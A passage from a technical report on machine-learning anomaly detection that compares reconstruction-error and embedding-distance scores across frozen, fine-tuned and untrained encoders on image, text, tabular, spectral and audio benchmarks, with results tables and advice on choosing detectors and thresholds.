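The other study found a much larger advantage for distance. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (Roman, Panek and colleagues, 2026) used simulated spectra of planets outside the solar system. Each spectrum is a row of 52 numbers recording how strongly the planet's atmosphere absorbs light at different wavelengths. The study treated atmospheres with almost no carbon dioxide as normal and those rich in it as anomalies. The autoencoder compressed each spectrum to eight numbers.

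The distance score here is the distance to the nearest of ten cluster centres, which take less computation to search than the full set of normal spectra. The table gives AUROC (%) at four levels of measurement noise (parts per million).

| Noise | Reconstruction error | Distance between codes | Distance between raw spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| 20 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
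| 30 | 89.3 | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| 50 | 79.1 | 95.4 | 88.4 |

With little noise, reconstruction error is slightly better than the distance between codes, but at 50 parts per million it is 16 points worse. As with pixel noise, most of this noise stays in the reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder with eight code numbers would leave 44/52, or 85%, of the noise energy there and pass only 15% to the code. A non-linear network won't match these figures exactly, but it should also leave most of the noise in the reconstruction error.

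The code also beats the raw spectra at every noise level, unlike the learned embeddings on ODDS. Neighbouring wavelengths are strongly related, and a few physical quantities determine the whole spectrum, so compression can remove a lot of noise while keeping most of the signal. In this respect the spectra are more like images than a table of unrelated columns. However, Roman and colleagues tested only one kind of anomaly, and an encoder trained on normal spectra may not preserve the signs of another unfamiliar gas.

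### How much a random network can do

A distance score can work on random embeddings, as Sánchez Andreu's bearing data suggested. In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiplied each table row by random weights, normalised the result, applied a simple non-linear function and scored the output by Mahalanobis distance. Their method had a mean AUROC of 86.4% on 47 tables from the ADBench benchmark, the highest of the methods they compared, several of which train a network for each table.

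The non-linear steps are essential. With an exact mean and covariance, multiplying rows by any invertible matrix leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so random weights alone would add nothing. Yi and colleagues also give a formula for the average gap between the squared distances of anomalies and normal inputs:

gap = tr[Σ⁻¹(Σ_A − Σ)] + (μ_A − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal features and μ_A and Σ_A those of the anomalies. The second term can't be negative, but the first is negative if the anomalies vary less than normal inputs. In the 100-dimension example, where the anomalies had half the standard deviation, the first term is −75 and the second is 0, so Mahalanobis distance ranks the anomalies as more normal. A non-linear function changes both covariances and both means, which can improve the gap or make it worse.

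The normalisation also affects which anomalies the detector can find. For half of the features, Yi and colleagues rescale each row separately, which emphasises its pattern and discards its size. For the other half, they rescale each feature using all the normal data, so an unusually large row still stands out.

On photographs, they used random filters at several scales and compared each location with the same location in the normal pictures. The mean AUROC for finding defective pictures was 90.4% across 27 categories from MVTec and a similar collection. The best embeddings that Sohn and colleagues trained reached 86.5% on MVTec alone. The picture sizes and scoring methods differ too much to attribute the higher score to the random filters.

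Random weights are much less useful when the anomaly is a different kind of object. In tests by Sohn and colleagues, KDE on a random network barely separated cats from dogs (AUROC 50.8%), while the same detector reached 86.4% on a network trained on rotations. Comparing a trained encoder with a random copy therefore matters most for defects and tables.

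## Frozen, fine-tuned or trained end to end

Researchers can measure how much the encoder matters by changing it while keeping the anomaly score fixed. With kNN distance as the score, the choice of encoder often changes AUROC by several points on images and by 20 points or more on text. It makes very little difference on tabular data.

### Frozen image features

The simplest two-stage detector involves no training at all. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, took a ResNet, a standard image network, that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They stored its embeddings of the normal pictures and scored each test picture y by

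d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − F(y)‖²,

where F is the frozen network and the sum runs over the k stored embeddings f nearest to F(y). They call the method DN2.

They compared it with MHRot, an improved version of Golan and El-Yaniv's transformation classifier, which trains only on the normal pictures. The table gives AUROC as percentages.

| Normal data | MHRot | DN2 |
|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
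| Cats or dogs | 88.5 | 97.5 |
| One kind of flower | 65.9 | 93.9 |
| One species of bird | 64.4 | 95.2 |
| One kind of object seen from the air | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| One type of blood cell under a microscope | 60.5 | 82.9 |

DN2's lead is largest when normal pictures are scarce. The flower collection has only ten training pictures of each kind, too few for a network to learn much from scratch. MHRot also does poorly on aerial and microscope pictures, which have no natural upright position.

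On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, DN2 leads MHRot by only 2.4 points. Most of that lead comes from aeroplanes, on which DN2 reaches 93.9% and MHRot 77.5%. Over the other nine classes, DN2 averages 92.4% and MHRot 91.5%, and MHRot does better on birds, horses and ships.

One objection is that the network's pretraining data already includes many of the anomalous classes. ImageNet has labelled images of dogs, ships and lorries, for example, which are all anomalies when cats are the normal class. This overlap probably helps on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain the result on blood cells, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs.

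### Why pulling normal embeddings together can destroy them

A frozen encoder ignores what the normal data look like until the distance is computed. Fine-tuning could make normal embeddings more compact and leave anomalies further out. In *PANDA* (2021), Reiss, Cohen and colleagues start from the same kind of pretrained ResNet and minimise the Deep SVDD loss,

L = Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²,

where ψ is the encoder being fine-tuned, the sum runs over the normal pictures, and c is their mean embedding before fine-tuning.

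As in Deep SVDD, the loss is lowest when the encoder collapses, mapping every input to the same point. Long before that, the encoder can lose a feature that distinguishes anomalies because keeping it doesn't lower the loss.

Reiss and colleagues followed this process on one class of CIFAR-100. Normal and anomalous test pictures both moved towards the centre throughout training. But the anomalies' distance relative to the average distance of the training pictures first rose and then fell, and AUROC rose and fell with it. For example, suppose the average squared distance is 100 for normal pictures and 150 for anomalies. If fine-tuning reduces these to 20 and 50, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If fine-tuning continues until both are 1, the ratio falls to 1 and the detector is useless, even though the training loss has improved throughout.

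Their simplest remedy is to stop after a fixed number of updates, which on CIFAR-10 means 15 passes over the normal data. Another is to save a copy of the network every five passes and score a test picture by

s(x) = maxₜ ‖ψₜ(x) − c‖² / sₜ,

where ψₜ is the t-th saved network and sₜ is the average squared distance of the training pictures under it. An anomaly with ratios of 1.5, 2.5 and 1 gets a score of 2.5, so nobody has to know in advance which copy is best.

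The third remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which comes from research on teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones. It adds a penalty for moving the weights θᵢ away from their pretrained values θᵢ⁰:

L + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

The factor Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to weight i, so changing a weight that matters more for recognising ImageNet's objects adds a larger penalty. Computing the factors takes 100 small batches of ImageNet pictures, and ImageNet is not needed after that.

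The table gives AUROC in per cent. The column for saved copies uses the score s(x) above, and the other columns use kNN distance.

| Normal data | Frozen | Fixed stopping point | Best saved copy per picture | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| One of 20 groups in CIFAR-100 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| One class of Fashion-MNIST | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
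| Cats or dogs | 96.0 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| One kind of object seen from the air | 93.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |

With a fixed stopping point, fine-tuning on cats or dogs made detection four points worse than no fine-tuning. Someone without labelled anomalies would not have noticed the drop. Fine-tuning with EWC never did worse than the frozen network, but it did no better on CIFAR-100. Even with EWC, fine-tuning all the layers tends to collapse the features, so Reiss and colleagues recommend changing only the later ones. They also found that MVTec, which has about 240 normal pictures per category, is too small for this kind of fine-tuning.

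Deep SVDD tried to prevent collapse by restricting the network's architecture. It succeeded, but its training hardly improved the features it started from. When Reiss and colleagues replaced that training with whitening, a fixed linear rescaling that gives the embeddings the same spread in every direction, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 64.8% to 64.6%.

### The same test with better encoders

Reiss and colleagues compared several of these detectors in their 2022 paper. All the figures are from tests with one class of CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

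| Network | How it was trained | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MHRot | Transformation prediction on normal pictures only | 90.1 |
| CSI | Contrastive training on normal pictures only | 94.3 |
| ResNet | ImageNet with labels, then frozen | 92.5 |
| DINO | ImageNet without labels, then frozen | 97.1 |
| PANDA | ImageNet with labels, then fine-tuned for compactness | 96.2 |
| MSAD | Pretrained, then fine-tuned with a contrastive loss | 97.2 |
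| DINO, fine-tuned | ImageNet without labels, then DINO's own task on normal pictures | 98.4 |

Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning guarantees a better result. CSI beats the frozen ResNet without training on any outside images, and frozen DINO beats the fine-tuned ResNet. Replacing ResNet with DINO gains 4.6 points, fine-tuning ResNet gains 3.7, and fine-tuning DINO gains 1.3, which is nearly half of the improvement still possible.

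CIFAR-10 is close to solved, so results on it are a poor guide to performance on harder data. On the vehicle photographs with bicycles as anomalies, PANDA did no better than frozen DINO, but with the photographs cropped to the object, it led 77.0% to 73.4%. It also led 78.4% to 74.5% on a version of the bird test that treated several species as normal. The ranking of the two encoders on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't carry over to these tests.

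### Fine-tuning a text encoder on labels

PANDA fine-tunes without labels. Builders of text classifiers often have labels for their normal data and fine-tune on those. This changes the embedding differently, because the encoder only has to keep what separates the classes and can discard the rest.

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning RoBERTa affects anomaly detection. In four of their eight tests, the anomalies come from a new source but belong to the same classes, such as long film reviews when the normal data are short ones. In the other four, they come from the same source but belong to new classes, such as requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. The table gives averages in per cent.

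| RoBERTa | Score | New source: AUROC | New source: FPR95 | New classes: AUROC | New classes: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | kNN distance | 92.7 | 28.7 | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | kNN distance | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 32.8 |
| Frozen | Mahalanobis distance | 93.3 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | Mahalanobis distance | 72.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 33.9 |

With both distances, fine-tuning greatly improves detection of new classes but harms detection of new sources even more. The most extreme case is a pair of film-review collections, one with short reviews averaging 19 tokens and the other with long reviews averaging 230. With the short reviews as normal data and a 95% threshold, kNN distance on the frozen network accepted none of the long reviews as normal, but after fine-tuning it accepted 88% of them.

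Chen and colleagues saved the network repeatedly during fine-tuning and trained simple classifiers on its embeddings to find out what it had lost. One classifier predicted a sentence's length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, the classifiers' accuracy and the AUROC for long reviews fell, while accuracy on the film-review task tended to rise. This is a correlation on one data set, though Chen and colleagues report similar trends on others.

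If lost features are the cause, protecting them should help. Training the new classification layer before the rest of the network reduced FPR95 for new sources from 81% to 60%, which is still twice the frozen network's 30%. The same change also raised FPR95 for new classes from 34% to 42%.

Combining the frozen and fine-tuned networks worked better. Chen and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance in each network, standardised each distance using its mean and standard deviation on held-out normal text, and averaged the two. FPR95 was 36.9% for new sources and 36.1% for new classes, close to the better network in each case. Averaging five fine-tuned networks gave 80.6% for new sources and 30.1% for new classes, so the gain comes from the frozen embedding, not from having more networks.

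### How far the choice of text embedding matters

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) tested a wider range of encoders without fine-tuning them on the normal data. It applied the same detectors to 33 embeddings, from models ranging from GloVe (a fixed table of word vectors) to large language models, on 12 tasks, including topics, film reviews and spam. With kNN distance (k = 3), mean AUROC was 67.6% for GloVe, 69.8% for BERT and 77.7% across all 33 embeddings. It was 90.7% when the best embedding was chosen separately for each task.

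That last figure is an upper limit on what to expect in practice, because the best embedding was chosen after seeing the labelled anomalies, and no embedding was best on every task. The choice of embedding can decide whether a detector works at all. With text-message spam as the anomalies, kNN distance on BERT embeddings had an AUROC of 33.4%, so it usually rated spam as more normal than ordinary messages, while the best embedding gave 94.6%.

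### Frozen and fine-tuned networks for tables

For a long time, there was no general pretrained encoder for tables. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic tables, may be one. Given a labelled table and some new rows, it predicts the new rows' labels in one pass, without training on that table. *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) uses the embeddings TabPFN computes while making its predictions, instead of the predictions themselves.

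Their frozen method, ZEN, averages kNN distances from the last four of the network's 24 blocks. It does this for the full table and for several random halves of the columns. It also gives each stored row a trust weight w, which is low if the row lies far from its own neighbours, and divides every distance to that row by w. The average weights they measured were 0.70 for stored anomalies and 1.16 for normal rows. At those weights, a distance of 1 counts as 1.43 to a stored anomaly and 0.86 to a normal row, which makes a new anomaly easier to detect when it lies near a stored one.

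FOCUS, the fine-tuned method, adds the compactness loss and applies the trust weights to it so that suspicious rows have less influence. To limit collapse, it makes only two passes over the data and averages the model weights saved after each. The table gives mean AUROC in per cent on the 47 data sets of ADBench. In the contaminated version, the stored data contain anomalies at the same rate as the test data.

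| Detector | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on the raw columns | 85.1 | 73.9 |
| ZEN (frozen TabPFN) | 85.2 | 79.7 |
| FOCUS (fine-tuned TabPFN) | 85.9 | 80.0 |

On clean data the pretrained encoder adds almost nothing, and kNN on the raw columns still has the best average rank of all 18 methods. Fine-tuning adds 0.7 points and improves results on 31 of the 47 data sets.

Most of ZEN's six-point advantage over raw kNN on contaminated data doesn't come from the encoder. Plain kNN distance on the frozen embeddings reaches 74.1%, only 0.2 points above the raw columns. Adding synthetic rows to the network's input contributes 0.9 points, the column subsets 1.9 and the trust weights 2.8. Trust weights need only distances, so they could be applied to the raw columns too. Until someone tests that, comparing ZEN with raw kNN can't show how much TabPFN contributes.

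Bershtman and Cohen also found and corrected a fault in ADBench's official code. The code duplicates the rows of the 12 smallest data sets before splitting them, so most test rows in those sets have an exact copy in the training set, at a distance of 0. Because of the correction, their averages may not be comparable with ADBench averages published in other studies, including the 86.4% that Yi and colleagues report for an untrained network.

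### A loss computed on frozen features

A detector can also combine a frozen, pretrained encoder with a loss by training a second network to reconstruct the encoder's features instead of the pixels. This avoids some of the problems of pixel reconstruction, because a good encoder discards much of the noise and fine texture that dominate pixel error.

*Dinomaly* (2024) does this for industrial defects. Its encoder is DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. A decoder receives the encoder's features through a bottleneck and learns to reproduce them on normal pictures. The score at location p is

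s(p) = 1 − cos(e(p), d(p)),

where e(p) is the encoder's feature vector and d(p) the decoder's. The picture's score is the mean over the highest 1% of pixels. For a picture of 392 × 392 pixels, that is an area of about eight of the encoder's 14 × 14 patches, so a scratch covering one patch still gets diluted, though far less than in an average over all 784.

The alternative is to store the patch features of normal pictures and measure the distance to them. PatchCore, a well-known detector from 2022, stores only a subset of the patches to save memory and search time. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) uses DINOv2 features and needs only a few normal pictures per category. It also compares encoders using the same scoring method, resolution and network sizes. DINOv2's AUROC was at least four points higher than that of networks trained on ImageNet labels, both on MVTec and on VisA, another defect dataset.

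On MVTec, Dinomaly reports an AUROC of 99.55% for finding defective pictures, with one network for all 15 categories. With scores this high, MVTec can hardly separate the best detectors any more. Locating the defects is harder, and Dinomaly reaches 94.8% on a measure that counts each defective region equally, whatever its size. On the same measure, PANDA reports 92.1% for its own stored-feature method and 85.7% for an earlier detector that trained networks to imitate frozen ImageNet features. In 2021, then, distance between stored features beat a loss on frozen features. Dinomaly, which uses such a loss, has since passed PANDA's result, but it also has a much stronger encoder.

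*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) tested the same method with different encoders. Nearly all the pretrained networks scored above 98% on MVTec. One trained to reconstruct pixels scored 95.3%, consistent with masked autoencoders' weak results under kNN distance. The encoders' ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier, explained 91% of the variation in detection scores. Because most scores fell between 98% and 100%, a single low one may account for much of that correlation.

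Feature reconstruction does less well when the anomaly is a different kind of object. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) ranks Dinomaly second on MVTec but reports a considerably better result than Dinomaly's on CIFAR-10 when several classes are treated as normal.

The best evidence comparing loss and distance directly on the same frozen features comes from text. Xiao and Fan trained an autoencoder on each of their 33 embeddings and used its reconstruction error as the score. Averaged over embeddings, AUROC was 78.9% for the autoencoder and 77.7% for kNN distance. The autoencoder was ahead on 10 of the 12 tasks, but most of its lead comes from one of them, a collection of company emails. With the best embedding for each task, kNN distance reached 90.7% and the autoencoder 89.5%. In a smaller test with embeddings from two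 language models, the autoencoder led by about two points on each. When the features are good and fixed, the choice between the two scores seems to matter little.

### Comparisons that change the encoder and the score together

Many claims that two-stage detectors beat end-to-end ones are based on comparing the distance between embeddings from a large pretrained encoder with the loss of a network trained on the normal data. Text-ADBench shows how misleading that comparison can be. It reports results for DATE, the end-to-end detector that spots replaced words, on 11 of its 12 tasks. The figures below are averages over those 11 tasks.

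| Detector | Encoder | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DATE | Trained on the normal text | 69.4 |
| kNN distance | BERT, frozen | 68.6 |
| kNN distance | Average over 33 frozen embeddings | 77.1 |
| kNN distance | Best frozen embedding for each task | 90.2 |

With BERT as the encoder, the two-stage detector is slightly worse than DATE. Its large advantage appears only with other encoders, so the distance score doesn't explain that advantage.

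*Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on seven collections that lead to the same conclusion. Its distance method, SIK, draws small random samples of normal embeddings and surrounds each sampled embedding with a sphere that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the sample. The anomaly score is the share of samples in which the test embedding lies outside every sphere. SIK had a mean AUROC of 74.8% with BERT embeddings and 85.4% with embeddings from an OpenAI model, compared with 78.6% for DATE. DATE beat all nine BERT-based detectors on four of the seven collections, but on six, at least one detector using the OpenAI embeddings beat DATE.

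Cao and colleagues also tuned the settings of most of the two-stage detectors but copied the end-to-end results from an earlier benchmark. One of the end-to-end methods, FATE, learns from a few labelled anomalies, so its training data also differ. A better encoder doesn't help every detector. Isolation forest's mean score fell from 64.2% with BERT to 57.1% with the OpenAI embedding.

A method trained end to end doesn't necessarily score anomalies by a loss in the ordinary sense. CVDD is trained end to end, but it scores a text by its distance from learned vectors. In Text-ADBench, it beat kNN distance by 3.5 points when both used GloVe and lost by 18 points when both used BERT. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a next-token model, on the normal text. Its perplexity had an AUROC of 74.3% on new sources, against 92.7% for kNN distance on frozen RoBERTa, but this comparison changes the model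 as well as the score. When Mai and colleagues used BERT for both, the loss did better than distance.

The CIFAR-10 results are enough to fill in most of the grid from the start of the report. The figures are AUROC in per cent, and results that share a network's name come from the same network.

| Encoder | Loss score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the normal data only | 86.8 (rotation classifier's confidence, Sohn and colleagues) | 89.3 (KDE, same rotation classifier) |
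| Pretrained and frozen | Poor, no figure (masked autoencoder) | 78.1 (masked autoencoder), 92.5 (ResNet), 97.1 (DINO) |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 94.2 (PANDA, distance to the centre) | 96.2 (PANDA, kNN distance), 98.4 (DINO) |

PANDA's loss is the squared distance to the centre, so its last row allows a fair comparison of the two scores. Changing the score on the same network gains 2.5 points in the top row and 2.0 in the bottom one. Keeping the distance score and changing the encoder can gain or lose far more.

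DN2 outperforms MHRot, but the two methods differ in both encoder and score. DN2 measures distances between embeddings from a pretrained encoder, while MHRot trains its own encoder and uses the training loss as its score. DN2's lead of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 is about what Sohn and colleagues gained by changing the score alone, so it isn't clear that pretraining helped there. On flowers and birds, the pretrained encoder is the more likely cause of DN2's lead of around 30 points.

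The value of an encoder depends on the score used with it, so even a complete grid would not always separate their contributions. When Reiss and colleagues started MHRot from pretrained weights and kept its own score, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the rotation.

| Starting weights | Accuracy on normal pictures (%) | Accuracy on anomalies (%) | Gap |
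|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.0 | 51.6 | 42.4 |
| Pretrained | 92.3 | 61.3 | 31.0 |

A network pretrained on images of objects can also predict the orientation of unfamiliar objects. This makes it a worse anomaly detector when the score is its loss on that prediction, because the score works only if the network does badly on anomalies. The same kind of pretraining made DN2 possible, which scores images by kNN distance instead.

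## Choosing and checking a score without labelled anomalies

A builder who has only normal data can't compute an AUROC, and so can't use it to choose the best detector. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which looks for anomalies in the interior sounds of electric cars, lists three other ways to choose among models that score by reconstruction error. The builder can pick the model with the lowest error on held-out normal data, test the models on synthetic anomalies, or pick the most "central" of the candidates.

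Choosing the model with the lowest error on normal data is a poor method, since the autoencoder in the five-point example rebuilt the far anomaly (6, 6) as perfectly as the normal points. Another method is to choose the most central model, the one that agrees most with the others, but models can agree because they share a fault. Testing models on made-up anomalies is more informative, provided that the real ones resemble them.

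### An order of work

The cheap checks come first, since they can rule out a score before anyone trains or tunes a network.

1. Say what kind of anomaly matters. It may be different content, such as a new topic or a new kind of object. It may be a wrong order or structure, such as shuffled words or columns that contradict one another. Or it may be a local defect, such as a scratch or one wrong figure in a long report.
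2. Check whether a pretrained encoder separates such things. Look up the nearest neighbours of a few dozen normal inputs, and try another encoder if they match by the wrong attribute.
3. Check whether the loss covers the input or only the model's own output, and how noisy the normal data are. Read the normal inputs with the highest loss. If they stand out only for random noise or serial numbers, the loss will keep flagging inputs like them.
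4. Run kNN distance on the raw inputs, or on a few simple measurements of them, as a baseline.
5. Compute both scores, ideally from the same network, and keep the values for single tokens or patches as well as the average.
6. Test all the candidates on made-up anomalies of the kind named in step 1.

The baseline in step 4 is hard to beat on sensor data as well as on tables. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reviews work on time series that used only the least problematic benchmarks and corrected flaws in the evaluation. In that work, simple methods consistently outperformed elaborate networks, and the reconstruction error of PCA, with a simple rescaling, outperformed both. Running PCA alongside kNN takes almost no extra time and gives the builder a simple loss score and a simple distance score.

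Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TPA-AD*, trained a network to detect bearing faults from vibrations and scored test windows by kNN distance between embeddings. This method had the best average AUROC over 11 data sets (96.7%). On several recordings of bearings wearing out, though, kNN distance on the raw windows did almost as well, and some classical detectors were slightly better on individual measures. Scoring 8,983 windows took 0.06 seconds with raw kNN and 0.11 seconds with the network.

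For step 6, the kind of anomaly determines how to make the test inputs.

| Expected anomaly | Made-up version | Score to try first |
|---|---|---|
| New topic or kind of object | Inputs from a related source, or a known class held out of the normal data | kNN distance with a strong frozen encoder |
| Wrong order or broken relations | Text with blocks of words shuffled, or rows with one column taken from another row | Next-word loss for text; for tables, distance on an embedding trained to spot replaced columns |
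| Local defect | A patch copied to another part of the picture, or one altered sentence | Patch or token scores, averaged over the highest few per cent |

The last column is only a place to start, especially for shuffled text, on which Mai and colleagues did not test kNN distance.

### Picking an encoder with made-up pictures

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tested how well synthetic anomalies identify the best encoder. The candidates were ten frozen networks trained on ImageNet, each used with kNN distance (k = 3) as the anomaly score. For most tasks they took 20 normal pictures and made 100 anomalies from them with each of two methods. One method copies a patch of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture. The other uses a pretrained diffusion model to combine the content of one normal picture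 with the style of another. They kept the encoder that best separated the synthetic anomalies from other normal pictures.

The table gives the chosen encoder's AUROC (%) on real anomalies. "Hardest" means that only the most difficult other species counted as anomalous.

| Task | Always the largest encoder | Chosen with blends | Chosen with pasted patches | Best encoder for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
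| One bird species against all others | 98.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| One bird species against the hardest other | 65.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Industrial defects, MVTec | 73.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 75.7 |
| Industrial defects, VisA | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |

When all other birds counted as anomalies, using the blends to choose an encoder gave the best one for 109 of the 200 species. Always choosing the largest encoder gave the best one for 32, and a random choice would do so for about 20. On MVTec, using either kind of made-up anomaly gave the best encoder for only two of the 15 products, hardly better than chance.

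Fung and colleagues also plotted the embeddings. Blends lay near the real anomalies when those were other species, and pasted patches lay near them when they were small defects. Resemblance alone was evidently not enough, since choosing a detector with pasted patches still worked badly on MVTec. The candidate detectors may be part of the problem. A scratch has little effect on the embedding of a whole picture, and even the best of the ten encoders reached only 75.7%, far below detectors that compare image patches, so better selection among these candidates can't close the gap.

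Unrelated pictures are no use as anomalies in this test. When Fung and colleagues used random photographs from another collection, nearly every encoder had an AUROC close to 100%, so they couldn't use the results to rank the encoders.

### Choosing among 208 sound detectors

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, asked how well normal data alone can predict a distance detector's performance. They used recordings of industrial machines from four years of a public challenge, which gave them 174 selection tasks with 1,000 normal recordings each. They combined four frozen audio encoders, which turn a recording into a sequence of embeddings, with 52 ways of pooling the sequence into one embedding, for a total of 208 candidate systems. The anomaly score is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest normal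 embedding.

Their starting point is a lower limit on AUROC. Let Δ be the score of a random anomaly minus the score of a random normal input, so that AUROC is the probability that Δ is positive. Let μ be the mean of Δ, and let V_N and V_A be the variances of the normal and anomalous scores. Because the two inputs are independent, the variance of Δ is V_N + V_A. Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with variance V falls μ or more below its mean with a probability of at most V/(V + μ²). Falling that far would make Δ zero or negative, so if μ is positive,

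AUROC ≥ μ² / (μ² + V_N + V_A).

Suppose μ is 2 and both variances are 1. The limit is then 4/6, or 67%, while the true AUROC for Gaussian scores would be 92%. If V_N rises to 4, the limit falls to 44% and the true AUROC to 81%. The limit is too loose to predict performance, but here it falls along with the true AUROC, so it might still be useful for ranking candidates.

Normal data supply only V_N, so the simplest method is to choose the system whose normal scores vary least. To estimate the other two terms, Wilkinghoff and Tan made artificial anomalies from the normal embeddings. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen system's AUROC fell below the best candidate's. Every result in it that uses artificial anomalies also uses the limit above.

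| Basis for the choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.93 |
| Lowest variance of normal scores | 5.53 |
| Sequences stitched together from different recordings | 8.62 |
| Samples from a Gaussian fitted to normal embeddings | 5.67 |
| Each coordinate taken from a different normal embedding | 4.97 |
| A mixture that adds real recordings of other machines and settings | 4.33 |
| Labelled anomalies from related machines | 4.35 |

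Choosing an encoder by the low variance of its scores is better than choosing at random, but the rank correlation between low variance and true AUROC was only 0.16. Scores from different encoders vary on different scales, possibly in part because their embeddings spread over different numbers of dimensions. In the formula for kNN density, the log distance equals a constant minus the log density, all divided by the number of dimensions. If two encoders have equally uneven densities but one spreads its embeddings over twice as many dimensions, its scores have a quarter of the variance, but this doesn't make it any better at finding anomalies.

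Taking each coordinate from a different embedding works fairly well and needs no labels. Each coordinate keeps an ordinary value, but the coordinates no longer relate to each other in the usual way, much as in the near anomaly (0.5, −0.5). Adding recordings of other machines or settings helps further if the builder has labels for them.

The stitched sequences did worse than a random choice, probably because pooling averages them into something that looks normal. When Wilkinghoff and Tan divided each distance by the typical distance nearby, a refinement called local density normalisation, the stitched anomalies scored no higher on average than normal recordings in about 30% of cases. Made-up anomalies are useful only if some candidates detect them and others don't, and pure random noise was so easy to detect that nearly every system had a measured AUROC of exactly 100%.

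Wilkinghoff and Tan also tested whether they could use their estimates to pick the better of two scores, plain or normalised distance, for a given system. On the evaluation sets, the coordinate-mixing method picked correctly in 66.2% of cases, but always choosing normalised distance would have been correct in 72.1%. They didn't test a loss score. The evidence for made-up anomalies is therefore about choosing an encoder, and a small advantage for loss or distance in step 6 is only weak evidence that it is the better score.

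### Holding out a class

If the normal data have class labels, the builder can hold out one class, fit the detector to the others and check whether it flags the held-out class. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the held-out class can reverse the direction of a score. With the same detector and settings, the AUROC is well above 50% for some held-out classes and well below 50% for others.

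A reversal happens when the held-out class lies in the middle of the normal data. Nine classes of photographs together cover a wide range, and pictures of the tenth may be closer to them than many normal pictures are to one another. The narrow Gaussian in 100 dimensions fails in the same way. Flipping the score doesn't fix this. If holding out birds gives an AUROC of 70% and holding out ships gives 30%, flipping the score only swaps the two values, and nobody knows which class the real anomalies will resemble.

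Ascárate and colleagues propose a warning index that needs no training. For each labelled input, they compute the share of its k nearest neighbours that belong to other classes, then average these shares. The index is 0 if every neighbourhood contains a single class, and about 0.9 if ten equally common classes mix at random.

They tried three detectors, including kNN distance, on the raw pixels and on the codes of a variational autoencoder. Imagenette is a set of ten classes from ImageNet.

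| Data | Representation | Index | Share of AUROCs below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% |

A high index is a good reason to distrust the test. A low one is less reassuring, since the two rows for Fashion-MNIST have almost the same index but very different rates of reversal. There are also only six rows, and none uses a pretrained encoder. The index would probably be much lower for DINO, whose nearest neighbours tend to match in content. A builder can compute the index before relying on a held-out class. Checking the AUROC for each class separately also helps, because several classes can be reversed even when the average is 60%.

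The finding doesn't overturn most of the CIFAR-10 results in the earlier sections, because those come from the opposite arrangement. One class is normal and the other nine are anomalies, so the detector has a much narrower set of normal data.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from normal data not used in training. Wang and colleagues show the errors that can result from setting it on training data instead. For each data set, they found the reconstruction error that only 1% of training windows exceeded, then counted how many held-out normal windows exceeded it and how many faults did not. They used this cutoff to control the strength of their synthetic anomalies, and they warn against using it as an alarm threshold.

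| Bearing data | Held-out normal windows above the line | Faulty windows below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test rig | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Train bogie parts under several conditions | 1.9% | 72.0% |
| Axle bearing of a high-speed train | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Wear test, bearing 1-3 | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Wear test, bearing 3-5 | 74.8% | 0.2% |

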